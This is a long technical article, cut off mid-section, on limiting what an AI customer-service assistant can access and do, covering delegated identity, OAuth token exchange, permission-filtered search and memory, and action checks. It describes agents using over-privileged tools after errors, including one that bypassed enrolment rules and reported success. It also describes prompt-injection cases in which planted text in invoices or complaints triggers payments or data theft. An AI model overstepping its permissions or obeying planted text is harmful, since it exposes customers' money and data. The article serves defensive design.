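The simplest design is a shared service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The assistant makes every request to the account system as "customer-assistant", which has permission to open every record because any customer might write in. If a customer tricks the model into requesting a stranger's record, the account system will return it. The account system's log lists every request under the same name, so an investigator has to match times against the application's log to find out who was in the conversation.

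The assistant can instead use the user's own access. The application passes on the customer's login, and the account system treats the request as if she had clicked a button on the website, so a fooled model can reach only her account. This works less well for a supervisor, whose login covers every disputed case and much else. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's analysis which found that cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. The paper also describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with its user's access token. One common type of token gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and covers every repository the user can access, though summarising one repository's open issues takes only two read-only tools. The log is also misleading, because it names the supervisor even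 when planted text caused the action.

In the third design, the assistant has its own identity and acts for a named user. Each request identifies both, and the system carries it out only if both have permission.

| Design | What a fooled model could reach | Whom the record names |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Every customer's account, through any tool the assistant has | The assistant |
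| User's own access | Everything the user's login covers | The user, even for actions she never requested |
| Agent identity acting for a named user | Only what both the user and the assistant may do | Both |

The last design takes more work because the systems behind the tools have to handle two names. Surapani and colleagues note that the final service can often identify only the credential holder. For example, the supplier's customers have no login at the payment system, so the refund tool would have to check the customer's rights itself and record both names before using its own credential.

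An agent identity needs managing, much like a staff account. Surapani and colleagues suggest recording who operates the agent, whom it acts for, which tools it has and how long its authority lasts. An identity can be registered, active, suspended or retired, and retiring it rather than deleting it keeps old log entries traceable. They warn that an agent can gain new powers without any change to its code. If someone connects a payment tool to an assistant that the supplier approved for reading bills, the supplier should review the approval.

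### The confused deputy

The risk in a shared account is older than language models. In 1988, Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code, on a computer service with many customers. Customers could choose the file where the compiler wrote debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics and the service kept its billing records. One customer gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The system allowed this because it checked only the compiler's permission, and not whether the customer had any right to change the file.

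Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had both its own authority and the customer's, and no way to specify which one it was using for each file. An assistant with a shared service account has the same problem when a customer types her neighbour's account number.

A capability, which combines the name of a thing with the permission to use it, removes this confusion. In Hardy's case, the customer would have had to open the output file herself and hand it to the compiler, and the system would have stopped her from opening the billing file. The supplier can do something similar by giving the model a refund tool that is tied to the logged-in customer's account and has no field for an account number. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework in their review that applies this approach all the way from the user to the tool.

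Running a tool with the user's permissions doesn't help when the attacker is someone else. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The main model passes this request to a helper model for finance without including the fact that the user asked only for a summary. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. If the user and the assistant are both allowed to make payments, checking their permissions won't stop this one. The system also has to check what the user asked for.

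### Authority that only narrows

Surapani and colleagues trace such failures through their five layers of principals, which look like this at the supplier.

| Layer | At the supplier | Role in a request |
|---|---|---|
| Human user | A customer, call-centre worker or supervisor | Makes the request, which can use only that person's rights |
| Operator | The supplier | Chooses tools, policies and credentials, and can forbid what a user asks for |
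| Orchestrating agent | The main model and the software around it | Plans the work and proposes tool calls |
| Sub-agent | A helper model that searches the refund rules | Does part of the work with part of the authority |
| Tool endpoint | The account, payment and mail systems | Carries out the action and returns text |

Delegating a task must never add authority, so a helper that searches the refund rules should get only the document search, even if the main model can also issue refunds. The main model summarises the task for the helper and may leave out a limit such as "read only". If the helper also gets the main model's credential, it can do everything the main model can.

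Macaroons, a type of access token from earlier security research, prevent this by letting any holder add restrictions to a token. The main model's software could add "document search only, for five minutes" before passing the token to the helper. The service that receives the token has to understand the restriction, but tool servers don't yet share a vocabulary for such limits.

Tool endpoints also supply text to the model. The account system, for example, carries out the assistant's requests and returns payment references that strangers wrote. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep two separate records, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where each piece of text came from. A safe decision needs both, since a valid chain of authority doesn't show whether a stranger's text prompted the request.

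### Putting both names in an access token

Token exchange, an extension of OAuth published in 2020, can put the user and the agent in the same access token. At the supplier, it would work like this:

1. The customer logs in, and the application receives an access token that names her.
2. The application gets another access token that names the assistant.
3. It sends both to the authorisation server and asks for an access token for the account system.
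4. The server checks that the assistant may act for this customer. It returns a new access token with the customer in the "subject" field and the assistant in the "actor" field.
5. The account system checks the permissions of both and writes both names in its log.

If a helper service exchanges this token for another, the new token's actor field names the helper, with the assistant nested inside it. The account system should base its decision on the customer and the current actor, and keep earlier actors only as history. A server can also issue an access token without an actor field, in which case the assistant looks exactly like the customer, as it does when it uses her own access.

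OAuth's usual permissions are too broad to describe a task. Surapani and colleagues give the example of "email.send", which does not specify a recipient or a purpose. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can specify a single transaction, such as a €64 refund to a particular account. This limits the damage if the model misuses the access token, but a person or system still has to work out the right details from the customer's request.

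### Roles, attributes and relationships

The account system also needs rules that decide what each named person may do. There are three common kinds:

| Kind of access | Example rule at the supplier | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| By role | Supervisors may settle disputed refunds | Gives every supervisor the same rights in every case |
| By attribute | Staff may change bank details if the caller's PIN matched in the last ten minutes | Fails if the information about the caller is wrong |
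| By relationship | A customer may read the bills of an account she holds | Cannot tell whether a series of permitted steps serves the task |

The attribute rule is safe only if the telephone software reports the PIN result. If the result came from the model, anyone who fooled the model could satisfy the rule. Surapani and colleagues recommend combining the three kinds, for example by using roles for broad rights and attributes for the circumstances of each request.

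### A customer and a supervisor

An action should go through only if the user and the assistant are both permitted to take it and the task requires it. Suppose the customer from the earlier example asks for her €64 refund, while a supervisor asks the assistant to help settle another customer's disputed refund of €310. The supplier limits the assistant to refunds of €200, so it cannot issue the €310 refund itself.

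| Request | Action | User may? | Assistant may? | Task needs it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's refund | Read her March bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Customer's refund | Refund €64 to her | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Customer's refund | Change her bank details | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Customer's refund | Read her neighbour's bill | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| Supervisor's case | Read the bills in dispute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
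| Supervisor's case | Pay the €310 | Yes | No | Yes | Refused, so he pays it himself |
| Supervisor's case | Read another customer's bills | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

If the assistant used a shared service account, only its own permissions would count, and the customer could get her neighbour's bill. If it used the supervisor's login, only his permissions would count, so text planted in a complaint letter could get the €310 paid and other customers' bills opened. Ordinary code has to check all three conditions for each request.

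### Tasks in ordinary language

The supplier can list what customers and its assistant may do, but the third condition depends on what someone types. "Sort out my March bill" could mean explaining it, correcting a meter reading, paying a refund or setting up instalments.

Christodorescu and colleagues show that even a clear request needs interpretation. An agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, should only be able to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change. By then, the agent may have read text written by strangers, which could influence any new permissions that a model works out from the conversation. Clearing the conversation first is safer, but the agent then loses the record of what it was doing.

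Researchers are trying to derive narrow permissions from requests automatically. Surapani and colleagues point out that a request can be ambiguous and a manipulated prompt could include more than the user intended to request. The supplier's problem is easier than that of a general assistant's maker, because most of its customers want one of a few things. It could define a fixed set of permissions for each task, such as "explain a bill" or "correct a bill", and have the customer choose the task from a menu before the model reads any stored text. Customers with unusual problems would need help from a person more often.

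Even when each tool has narrow permissions, an assistant can combine harmless facts into a sensitive one. For example, an address and a run of very low meter readings may suggest that a house is empty. The supplier could reduce this risk by giving a call-centre worker a household's readings only during a call with that household.

### What agents choose when they have a choice

Limiting tools would matter less if models reliably chose the least powerful tool that works. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools, any of which could complete the task alone. Three were ordinary, and three had more authority than necessary, for example because they skipped safety checks. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, but a second call would work. The powerful tools always worked on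 the first call. An agent counted as over-privileged if it used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

In one scenario, the user asked an agent running Qwen3-4B, a small model, to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool returned an error with an instruction to retry. The agent instead switched to an administrator's tool that bypasses the enrolment rules, then told the user that the student was enrolled.

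Six of the eleven agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Ordinary safety training cut one small model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

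The scripted errors explain much of the result. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios on its first call, in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. The rates therefore apply to agents whose tools are failing, not to everyday use. They also depend on the set-up. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) later ran the same scenarios on four of the six models that had exceeded 30%. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B exceeded it again, but DeepSeek-v3.2 fell to 18.6% and Llama-3.1-8B to 12.9%, from 55.9% in the original study. When no tool failed, two small Qwen models used a powerful tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios.

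### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa proposed giving agents an incentive to hold less authority. In their design, called elastic least privilege, an agent starts with a small baseline and can borrow more, up to a limit its owner sets. Each loan expires after a short time and uses up a budget that refills slowly. Some combinations of authority are forbidden regardless of the budget. Software outside the model enforces these rules. The model is shown how much budget each loan uses and can return authority it no longer needs.

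The price per minute, leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, is

price = (total weight of borrowed permissions) × 1 / (1 − φ)

Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The term φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. The main forbidden combination is untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something. If the session has one of the three, φ is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. If it has two, φ is 2/3 and the multiplier is 3, and the software refuses the third.

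In the worked example, a coding agent has read public comments, which are untrusted, and must repair a public project. Read access to the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units of the budget a minute. Read and write access uses 4 × 3 = 12, because writing adds a way to change something. The agent uses 93 units if it starts with read access, adds write access only when it has found the fault, and gives up both at the end. Holding both for 20 minutes from the start would use 240. In a simulated attack, planted text makes the agent collect private code, and it gets read access to eight private repositories before the budget runs out. The forbidden combination stops it from publishing any of them.

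These figures come from a simulation with settings chosen to illustrate the idea, so they are not evidence that real agents would behave this way. The protection also assumes that the agent can get authority only through the enforcing software and that every tool is labelled correctly. The rule could block ordinary refunds at the supplier, because a session that reads a payment reference and a customer's record has two of the three properties before it requests any money. The supplier would have to remove the strangers' text first or have someone approve an exception.

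The study that repeated the scenarios shares three authors with the proposal. It tested whether agents respond to visible tool costs, using eight models and 27,456 runs. The researchers labelled each tool's description with its class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10, and in some runs also told the model to prefer the least powerful tool. The table gives percentages of scenarios for five of the models.

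| Model | Powerful tool too early: no help | With cost notes | With notes and instruction | Task done without a powerful tool: no help | With notes and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 16.2 | 6.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 2.9 | 18.8 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 20.0 |

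Cost notes alone mostly delayed use of the powerful tool. On Qwen3.5-397B, early use fell by 19.3 points, but use after all three ordinary tools had failed once rose by 15.1 points, even though a retry would have worked. The instruction advised retrying, which probably explains why combining it with the notes worked better. Notes about response time, added as a control, did not reduce early use on any model, so the content of the cost notes mattered.

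Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a low completion rate because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. The benchmark counts this as an unfinished task, but the supplier might prefer it to a forced refund. Parkinson and colleagues ran each condition only once, and their results support using tool labels as an easy aid. They did not test the more ambitious parts of the proposal, such as budgets, loans or any other enforcement. The supplier would be safer leaving the tool that changes bank details out of a refund conversation, because the model cannot switch to a tool it does not have.

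### The NIST project on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering how existing identity standards should apply to agents. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) requested comments on a possible project. Its questions include how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, how to link an agent's identity to that of the person it acts for, and how to decide whether a user may see what an agent has combined from several sources.

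The standards under consideration included OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE, along with one for creating and cancelling identities across systems and one for access rules based on attributes. The intended result is a practice guide with example systems that NIST would build from commercial products.

Comments on the paper closed on 2 April 2026. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk on 10 November. Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper, still describes the project as planned, so it has not yet led to a guide or a standard. Booth and colleagues proposed to start with agents inside organisations and leave public-facing ones for possible later work. The first guide would therefore be a better fit for the assistant that the supplier's call-centre staff use than for the one its customers use.

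## Limiting what document search and memory return

Restricting the assistant's tools does not protect a file that document search pastes into the context window. Unless the supplier adds a permission check, search and memory return whatever text resembles the question, even if the reader has no right to see it.

### From a file to a passage

Document search, often called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), uses an index built before anyone asks a question. Software cuts each file into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The index stores each vector with its text. When a customer asks why her bill doubled, the same embedding model turns her question into a vector, the index returns the passages with the closest vectors, and the application pastes them into the language model's context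 window.

Files can lose their permissions when they are indexed for search. Suppose the supplier keeps its guide to settling disputes in a folder that only supervisors can open. The indexing software copies the text using its own login, which can open every folder. Unless someone programs it to copy the list of permitted readers too, a passage from the supervisors' guide looks the same in the index as one from the public website. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) points out that vector databases are built to find similar passages, not to decide who may see them.

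The supplier needs to store the permitted roles with every passage. It can apply these roles by filtering passages before or after the search, or by building a separate index for each group.

### Three ways to filter

According to OpenFGA, an open-source permission service, filtering after the search is the most common approach. The index returns the passages closest to the query, and the application checks whether the user may read each one and sends only the permitted ones to the model. This may leave too few passages.

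Suppose the index holds 50,000 passages and call-centre staff may read 5,000 of them. If the application needs five passages and fetches 20, about two will pass the permission check on average. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) estimates that the search has to widen in proportion to the ratio of all passages to permitted ones. That ratio is ten to one here, so the application should fetch about 50.

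The average share of restricted passages across an index can mislead, because restricted passages cluster by subject. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) gives the exact condition for a shortage. If the application fetches α times as many passages as it needs, it will have too few permitted ones whenever more than 1 − 1/α of those fetched are restricted, which is three quarters when α = 4. A question about disputed refunds could easily exceed that share, even if staff may read most of the index, because the closest passages come from the supervisors' guide.

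Filtering before the search avoids this shortage but can be slow. Many vector indexes are networks in which each vector links to its near neighbours, and the search moves from link to link. If most neighbours are off limits, the search may miss permitted passages or take a longer route. Comparing the question with every permitted passage misses none of them, and Han and colleagues found it faster than a network index for small groups. A search limited to one customer's 30 letters, for example, needs no index.

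Separate indexes give fast and complete results, but they duplicate every passage that several groups share. In tests reported in *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025), one index per role took 27 times the storage of a single shared index. Overlapping partial indexes, the method the paper proposes, answered up to six times faster than filtering after the search and used 1.4 times the storage. Han and colleagues report that their newer method is between 9 and 43 times faster than HoneyBee, although both teams measured their own designs. With separate indexes, the supplier would store each shared passage at most three times, because it has only three groups of users.

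| Method | Missed results | Speed | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter after the search | Likely if the user may read only a small part of the index | Slows as the search widens | Low, since the check can use live permissions |
| Filter before the search | Few if the index supports filters well | Good for small groups, may be slow for large ones | Permission labels in the index must stay current |
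| Separate indexes | Few | Fast | Extra storage, and passages to move when permissions change |

The evidence on leakage supports enforcing permissions in the database. A survey, *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), cites a test in which database rules on who may read each row cut leakage between customer organisations from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. It also cites a finding that searching first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. That figure probably counts text that reached some part of the search software, because filtering before the application builds the context window still keeps the text from the model.

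Using a language model as the filter is a weaker choice. *ARBITER* (2025) tested this approach with several layers of checks and concluded that it did not yet perform well enough for companies to deploy.

### When a permission changes

A permission label in an index is a copy, so it can go out of date. If the supplier updates its index at two each morning and someone restricts a file at noon, the old label stays in force for 14 hours. Checking results directly against the permission system after the search makes the change take effect almost at once. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* describes this as a trade-off between responding quickly to changes and returning a full set of results.

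The supplier can reduce the problem by storing roles in the index instead of people's names. Zhong and colleagues observe that roles tend to stay the same while their members change often. If a supervisor moves to another department, the application looks up her new role when she next asks a question, and the labels in the index stay the same. The supplier can also combine the methods by filtering on roles inside the index and then checking the five chosen passages against live permissions.

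Removing passages can be harder than relabelling them. Han and colleagues note that removing a role's vectors from a shared network of them can break the links that other searches use and force a complete rebuild. Separate indexes limit the rebuild to one part of the collection.

### What an index gives away

Turning text into vectors does not encrypt it. The vectors must preserve meaning for the search to work, so a thief with the same embedding model can guess at the text, convert the guess into a vector and compare it with the stolen ones. Researchers have also trained software to turn vectors back into text, which works best on short passages. Most thieves would not need this software, since the index usually keeps the original text beside the vector. The supplier should protect the index as carefully as the files, and delete a passage's vector when it deletes the passage.

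An index can also leak hidden data to someone with an ordinary login. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, studied widely used databases that run a query over all the data and then remove what the user may not see. Hidden records affected how long a query took or how the visible results scored. By combining many queries, the researchers reconstructed whole hidden records in PostgreSQL and approximate text in two search systems. Their targets included PostgreSQL's row-level security, the kind of rule that stopped the leaks between organisations, because the database may run part of a query before applying the rule, for speed.

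These attacks require the attacker to choose and run many queries. A customer who types questions to the assistant has less control than someone who writes database queries, but prompt injection might give her more. The supplier's code should therefore fix the form of each query and let the model supply only the search words. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) goes further by deciding permissions from labels alone, before the software fetches or ranks any sensitive content, so the order of the results reveals nothing.

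### Files that were always shared too widely

A correct filter enforces a file's permissions even if they were set by mistake. Suppose an employee saved a spreadsheet of households with medical equipment in a folder that all staff can open. Nobody noticed for years because finding it required knowing where to look. After the supplier indexes the folder, a call-centre worker who asks which customers need advance warning of a power cut may receive a list of names without breaking any rule.

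*AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing company AI, warns that similarity search may return sensitive information that people would not see through ordinary applications. It recommends considering the purpose of a request as well as the user's identity. The supplier can start by indexing only folders whose owners have reviewed the permissions. Searching the index for words such as "dialysis" or "salary" from an ordinary staff account would then show what the review missed.

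### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Some companies also label documents to restrict what software may do with them. In Microsoft 365, a company can mark emails as confidential and set data loss prevention rules that stop automated tools from processing them. Willing (2026) reports in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* that Microsoft's Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite such rules. The fault was first detected on 21 January 2026.

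Microsoft acknowledged the fault in a notice to administrators. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* attributes the fault to a code error. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, the bug did not affect inboxes and Microsoft has deployed a fix. But sent replies often contain the messages they answer, so some incoming mail was probably exposed too. These accounts agree but rely heavily on Microsoft's notice.

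Intelligibberish's blog post *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) reports that Microsoft said nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. That fits the folders involved, which hold a user's own drafts and sent mail. If Microsoft is right, the permission check worked but the label check failed. The label still mattered, because a company may trust an employee with an email but not want an assistant to copy its contents into a summary.

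The failure was in ordinary code that missed two folders, so moving a rule out of the prompt is not enough by itself. The supplier can place a harmless test document with a unique phrase in every restricted folder, then search for each phrase from a customer's account and a staff account after every software update. Any result would reveal a gap before a customer found it.

### Who may read a memory

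Memory needs permissions as well, and they are harder to set because a note comes from a conversation and has no folder to copy them from. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes recording who was present when the assistant learned each fact. The application may put note *m* in the context window only if

V ⊆ Aud(*m*)

where V is the set of people who can see the current conversation and Aud(*m*) is the note's original audience. In other words, everyone present now must have been in the audience then.

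Suppose a married couple share an electricity account, and the wife tells the assistant in a private chat that she is moving out. The assistant's note of this will not appear in her husband's conversations, although he may read every bill. If both had taken part in the chat, either could see the note later. Giving each person a separate memory would also keep her secret, but would lose facts they had shared. When the software cannot tell who is present, it uses only public notes.

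Summaries can combine sources with different audiences, so in a follow-up, *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, Liu (2026) restricts each summary to people in the audience of every source. He tested the design on 10,000 synthetic histories of conversations among several people. No forbidden note entered any of 200,000 contexts, whereas a search that ignored audiences let forbidden notes into 82% of its contexts. The filtered search also found more of the notes people were entitled to, with recall 0.30 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, because forbidden notes no longer took up places among the top five. The recall result is more informative, since the design guarantees the absence of forbidden notes if the software identifies people correctly.

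The supplier also has to limit who can write notes. Liu's design keeps planted text from reaching anyone who wasn't already allowed to see it, but the text can still mislead those who are. Code should therefore accept only a few kinds of note, such as a preferred language or an open complaint, and record where each came from.

Notes about permission are especially risky. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) examined agents that remembered who had authorised what. After a filter removed notes that cited no one entitled to give permission, the remaining notes still authorised 149 of 2,772 forbidden requests, or 5.4%. They cited the right person but misstated the limits or left out a later withdrawal. In 60 trials using 30 such notes, an agent took the forbidden action 58 times, but it never did so with accurate records. If the supplier's memory contains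 "supervisor approved refunds up to €300", code should ignore the note and look up the approval.

Every note should have an expiry date that suits its purpose. A preferred language can stay until the customer changes it, while a note about a disputed reading might expire when the next bill is final. Deleting the note may not remove the information, because agents copy memories into summaries, vectors and caches (*Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents*, 2026). The software needs to record which copies came from which note so it can delete them together.

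### Shared caches

Some applications save answers in a cache and reuse one when a new question is similar enough, which is faster and cheaper than running the model again. If two customers ask "How much is my March bill?", a cache that compares only the questions would send the second customer the first one's bill, even if the model and the account tool worked correctly.

The supplier should save an answer in the cache shared by everyone only if it is based entirely on published documents. Answers from staff guides belong in a staff cache, and answers that use an account record should not be saved in either. Every saved answer needs to expire when one of its source documents changes or the supplier restricts access to that document. Otherwise the cache would keep providing text that the search no longer returns.

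### Whether models share only what suits the recipient

In principle, a model could read everything and tell each recipient only what is appropriate. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models do this. The researchers invented ten people with about 147 personal facts each, gave a model all of one person's facts, and asked it to write messages to recipients such as a landlord, a bank or a doctor. A fact could be necessary in one message and inappropriate in another.

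The violation rate is the share of protected facts that a model revealed at least once to someone who should not have them, across about 46 tasks with five attempts each. Completeness is the share of necessary facts that the model included.

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
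| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

GPT-5 revealed 0.1% of protected facts after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% when it repeated each task five times. A fact counts as revealed even if it leaks only once in some 200 messages, so these are not rates per message. The model disclosed different facts on different attempts at the same request, so a clean test run is weak evidence that the next one will be clean.

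The models usually recognised the relevant subject but shared too many details about it. When writing to a college's financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the necessary financial facts and 14% of the unnecessary ones. A more cautious prompt reduced violations but also made the model leave out facts the recipient needed.

The profiles are synthetic. GPT-5 labelled which facts were appropriate, and this may favour it in the comparison. The researchers kept only cases where the labels agreed across three attitudes to privacy. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, but a newer benchmark, *BenchPreS*, also finds that leading models struggle to hold back remembered preferences when they write to third parties.

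In one CIMemories experiment, Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the number of necessary facts constant and gradually added inappropriate ones to the memory. Violations rose steadily while completeness stayed level, so a filter that removed the inappropriate facts would have prevented leaks without making the answers less complete.

A low leak rate can also result from poor search. *MemArena* (2026) tested whether assistants withheld an owner's protected facts from other people, and found that when they did, it was mostly because their search had not found the fact. With keyword search, the right conversation was missing from the first ten results in 77% of 73 such questions. Better search could therefore make the assistant leak more. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning also weakened models' judgement about what to share. Even when a model withholds a fact, the fact may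 still influence its answer, as Fairoze and colleagues showed using trained decoders with the same kind of profile.

### One question from a customer and a call-centre worker

When a customer and a call-centre worker both ask the supplier's assistant why the March bill is so high, code assembles a different context for each.

| Source | Customer | Worker on a call |
|---|---|---|
| March bill and meter readings | Her own, identified by her login | The caller's, once the PIN matches |
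| Published refund rules | Yes | Yes |
| Staff guide to faulty meters | No | Yes |
| Supervisors' guide to disputes | No | No |
| Memory notes | Those recorded with her | Those that staff may read, for this account |
| Saved answers | Public cache | Public and staff caches |

The customer may learn that the reading was an estimate and that she can send a new one. The worker may also learn that her type of meter has a known fault. If the customer asks for the staff guide, the search should return no results, as it would for a document that does not exist, to avoid confirming that the guide exists.

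The worker's question may not identify one account, so it needs an extra check. If he types only a surname, a list of matching customers discloses their names and addresses. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends applying the permission rules before the software displays the list. The supplier could limit the list to accounts that match the caller's phone number or customer number.

If the worker then asks the assistant to email the caller an explanation, the caller's permissions matter as well as the worker's. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes that a system retrieve only documents that every participant may read. As with the email to a landlord, the supplier's code should start a fresh context with only the sources in the customer's column. The worker can still read a staff note aloud on the phone, so the screen should mark staff-only passages.

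## Checking each action before it runs

Filters on search and memory limit what the model reads, but not the actions it can request from other software. A customer who can read only her own bill can still request a refund that the supplier does not owe her, and planted text in her record can lead the model to request one without her knowledge. The policy enforcement point protects against both. It is ordinary code that checks each of the model's requests before a tool carries it out.

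### From request to refund

When the model requests the €64 refund, no money has moved yet. The enforcement point first compares the request with the supplier's own records.

| Check | Question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| User | Who is making the request, and in what role? | The login |
| Tool | Does this user's task include refunds? | The task she chose from the menu |
| Arguments | Is the March bill hers, and was it at least €64 too high? | The billing system, which has both €212 and €148 |
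| Destination | Which bank account will receive the money? | The account system |
| Limits | How much has she already received, and how much has the assistant paid out today? | The payment records |

If the answers satisfy the supplier's rules, the code passes the request to the credential broker. If not, it refuses the request or holds it for a person to decide. All the answers come from records that the model cannot change by writing text. If the code took the overcharge from the model's summary of the bill, someone could get €190 paid by planting a sentence that said the supplier owed €190.

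The code also returns the result to the model, so the model can explain it to the customer. A refusal should give only a general reason, such as "a member of staff has to look at this", because a thief could use a specific reason to learn the limits.

*OpenAgentFlow* (2026) recommends judging a pending action by the session's history and the origin of the action's data, as well as by its target and content. It also allows the code to rewrite a request instead of refusing it. The supplier's code could reduce a €190 request to €64, but refusing is safer here, since a wrong amount may be the only sign of an attack. Surapani and colleagues conclude from their review that the main remaining gaps are enforcement while an agent is running and limits on the combined effect of its actions.

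### One rule in plain words

The supplier's rule for customers' refunds could look like this:

```
ALLOW a refund IF
  the user is logged in as the account holder
  AND the user chose the task "correct a bill"
  AND the bill belongs to that account
  AND the amount is no more than the overcharge not yet refunded
  AND the money goes to the bank account on file
  AND that bank account has not changed for 30 days
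  AND the amount is no more than €200
  AND refunds to this customer, and to this bank account,
      each stay within €300 over 12 months
  AND the assistant's refunds today stay within €20,000
HOLD for staff IF only one or more of the last four conditions fail
REFUSE in every other case
```

Staff who settle refunds can read this and point out mistakes, even if they cannot program. The €64 refund passes, but a second request for the same €64 fails because no overcharge remains. Because of the final line, a situation nobody thought of leads to a refusal, not a payment.

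Software can also turn a written policy into rules of this kind. *NOMOS* (2026) tested this on customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer. Of the tool calls that a reference set of rules would refuse, the generated rules refused 228 of 234 for the airline and 153 of 190 for the retailer. If the software misses a clause, nothing enforces it and nobody gets a warning, so the supplier should test each clause of its policy with a request that breaks only that clause.

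*NOMOS* also describes a weakness in rules that rely on past transactions. If the supplier allowed refunds to any bank account that had paid towards the bill, a thief could pay one cent towards a stranger's bill and their account would qualify for refunds. The rule above avoids this by using the bank account on file. However, a rule about tool calls doesn't affect what the assistant writes, so the assistant could still promise a customer €300 that she will never receive.

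### Limits on the running total

A limit on each refund does not limit the total. If the supplier lowered its limit to €50, someone could request forty refunds of €50, and each would pass, for a total of €2,000. The overcharge condition does not fully prevent this, because customers can submit their own meter readings, and a low reading can create an overcharge.

Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe the same problem without a thief. A purchasing agent may spend up to $100 on each purchase and $250 a day. It makes three $90 purchases in one day and spends $270. The paper contains no experiment, but the example shows that a more accurate check on single purchases would not help, because each purchase is within its limit. The code has to keep a running total and check whether each new request would take it over the daily limit.

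The code also has to keep the total for the right person. With a cap of €300 per customer, the €50 refunds stop after six. Someone with forty customer accounts could still collect €50 on each, so the rule also counts refunds by the bank account that receives them. If that person has forty bank accounts too, only the daily limit applies. If two requests arrive together when a customer has already received €250, both could pass the check and bring her total to €350. To prevent this, the code must check the total and add to it in a single step that no other request can interrupt.

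A sequence of actions can break a rule even when there is no running total to check. In an example from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a user asks an assistant to read a document meant for partners and a confidential quarterly report, then email a combined summary to an outside partner. Reading either document is allowed, but sending the email is not, and only the session history reveals the violation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes keeping a record of what the agent has read, copied and shared, which the code checks before every call. The check returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown". The supplier could hold requests that return "unknown".

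The code should take its counts from original records. In another case from Kurady and colleagues, an insurer sends any application with three or more problems to a senior person. Software finds four problems. Later steps, each following its instructions, correct one, remove another as a duplicate and dismiss a third as too small to matter, so the final check counts only one. If the supplier reviews accounts with three disputed readings in a year, it should count the disputes in the account system, not in the model's summary.

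### Checking again when the money moves

A correct check can be out of date by the time the action happens. The same insurer sends an application to a manager if the customer has more than $250,000 in past losses. The software finds $210,000 in losses and lets an application through. A later document adds $75,000, and nothing checks the new total of $285,000.

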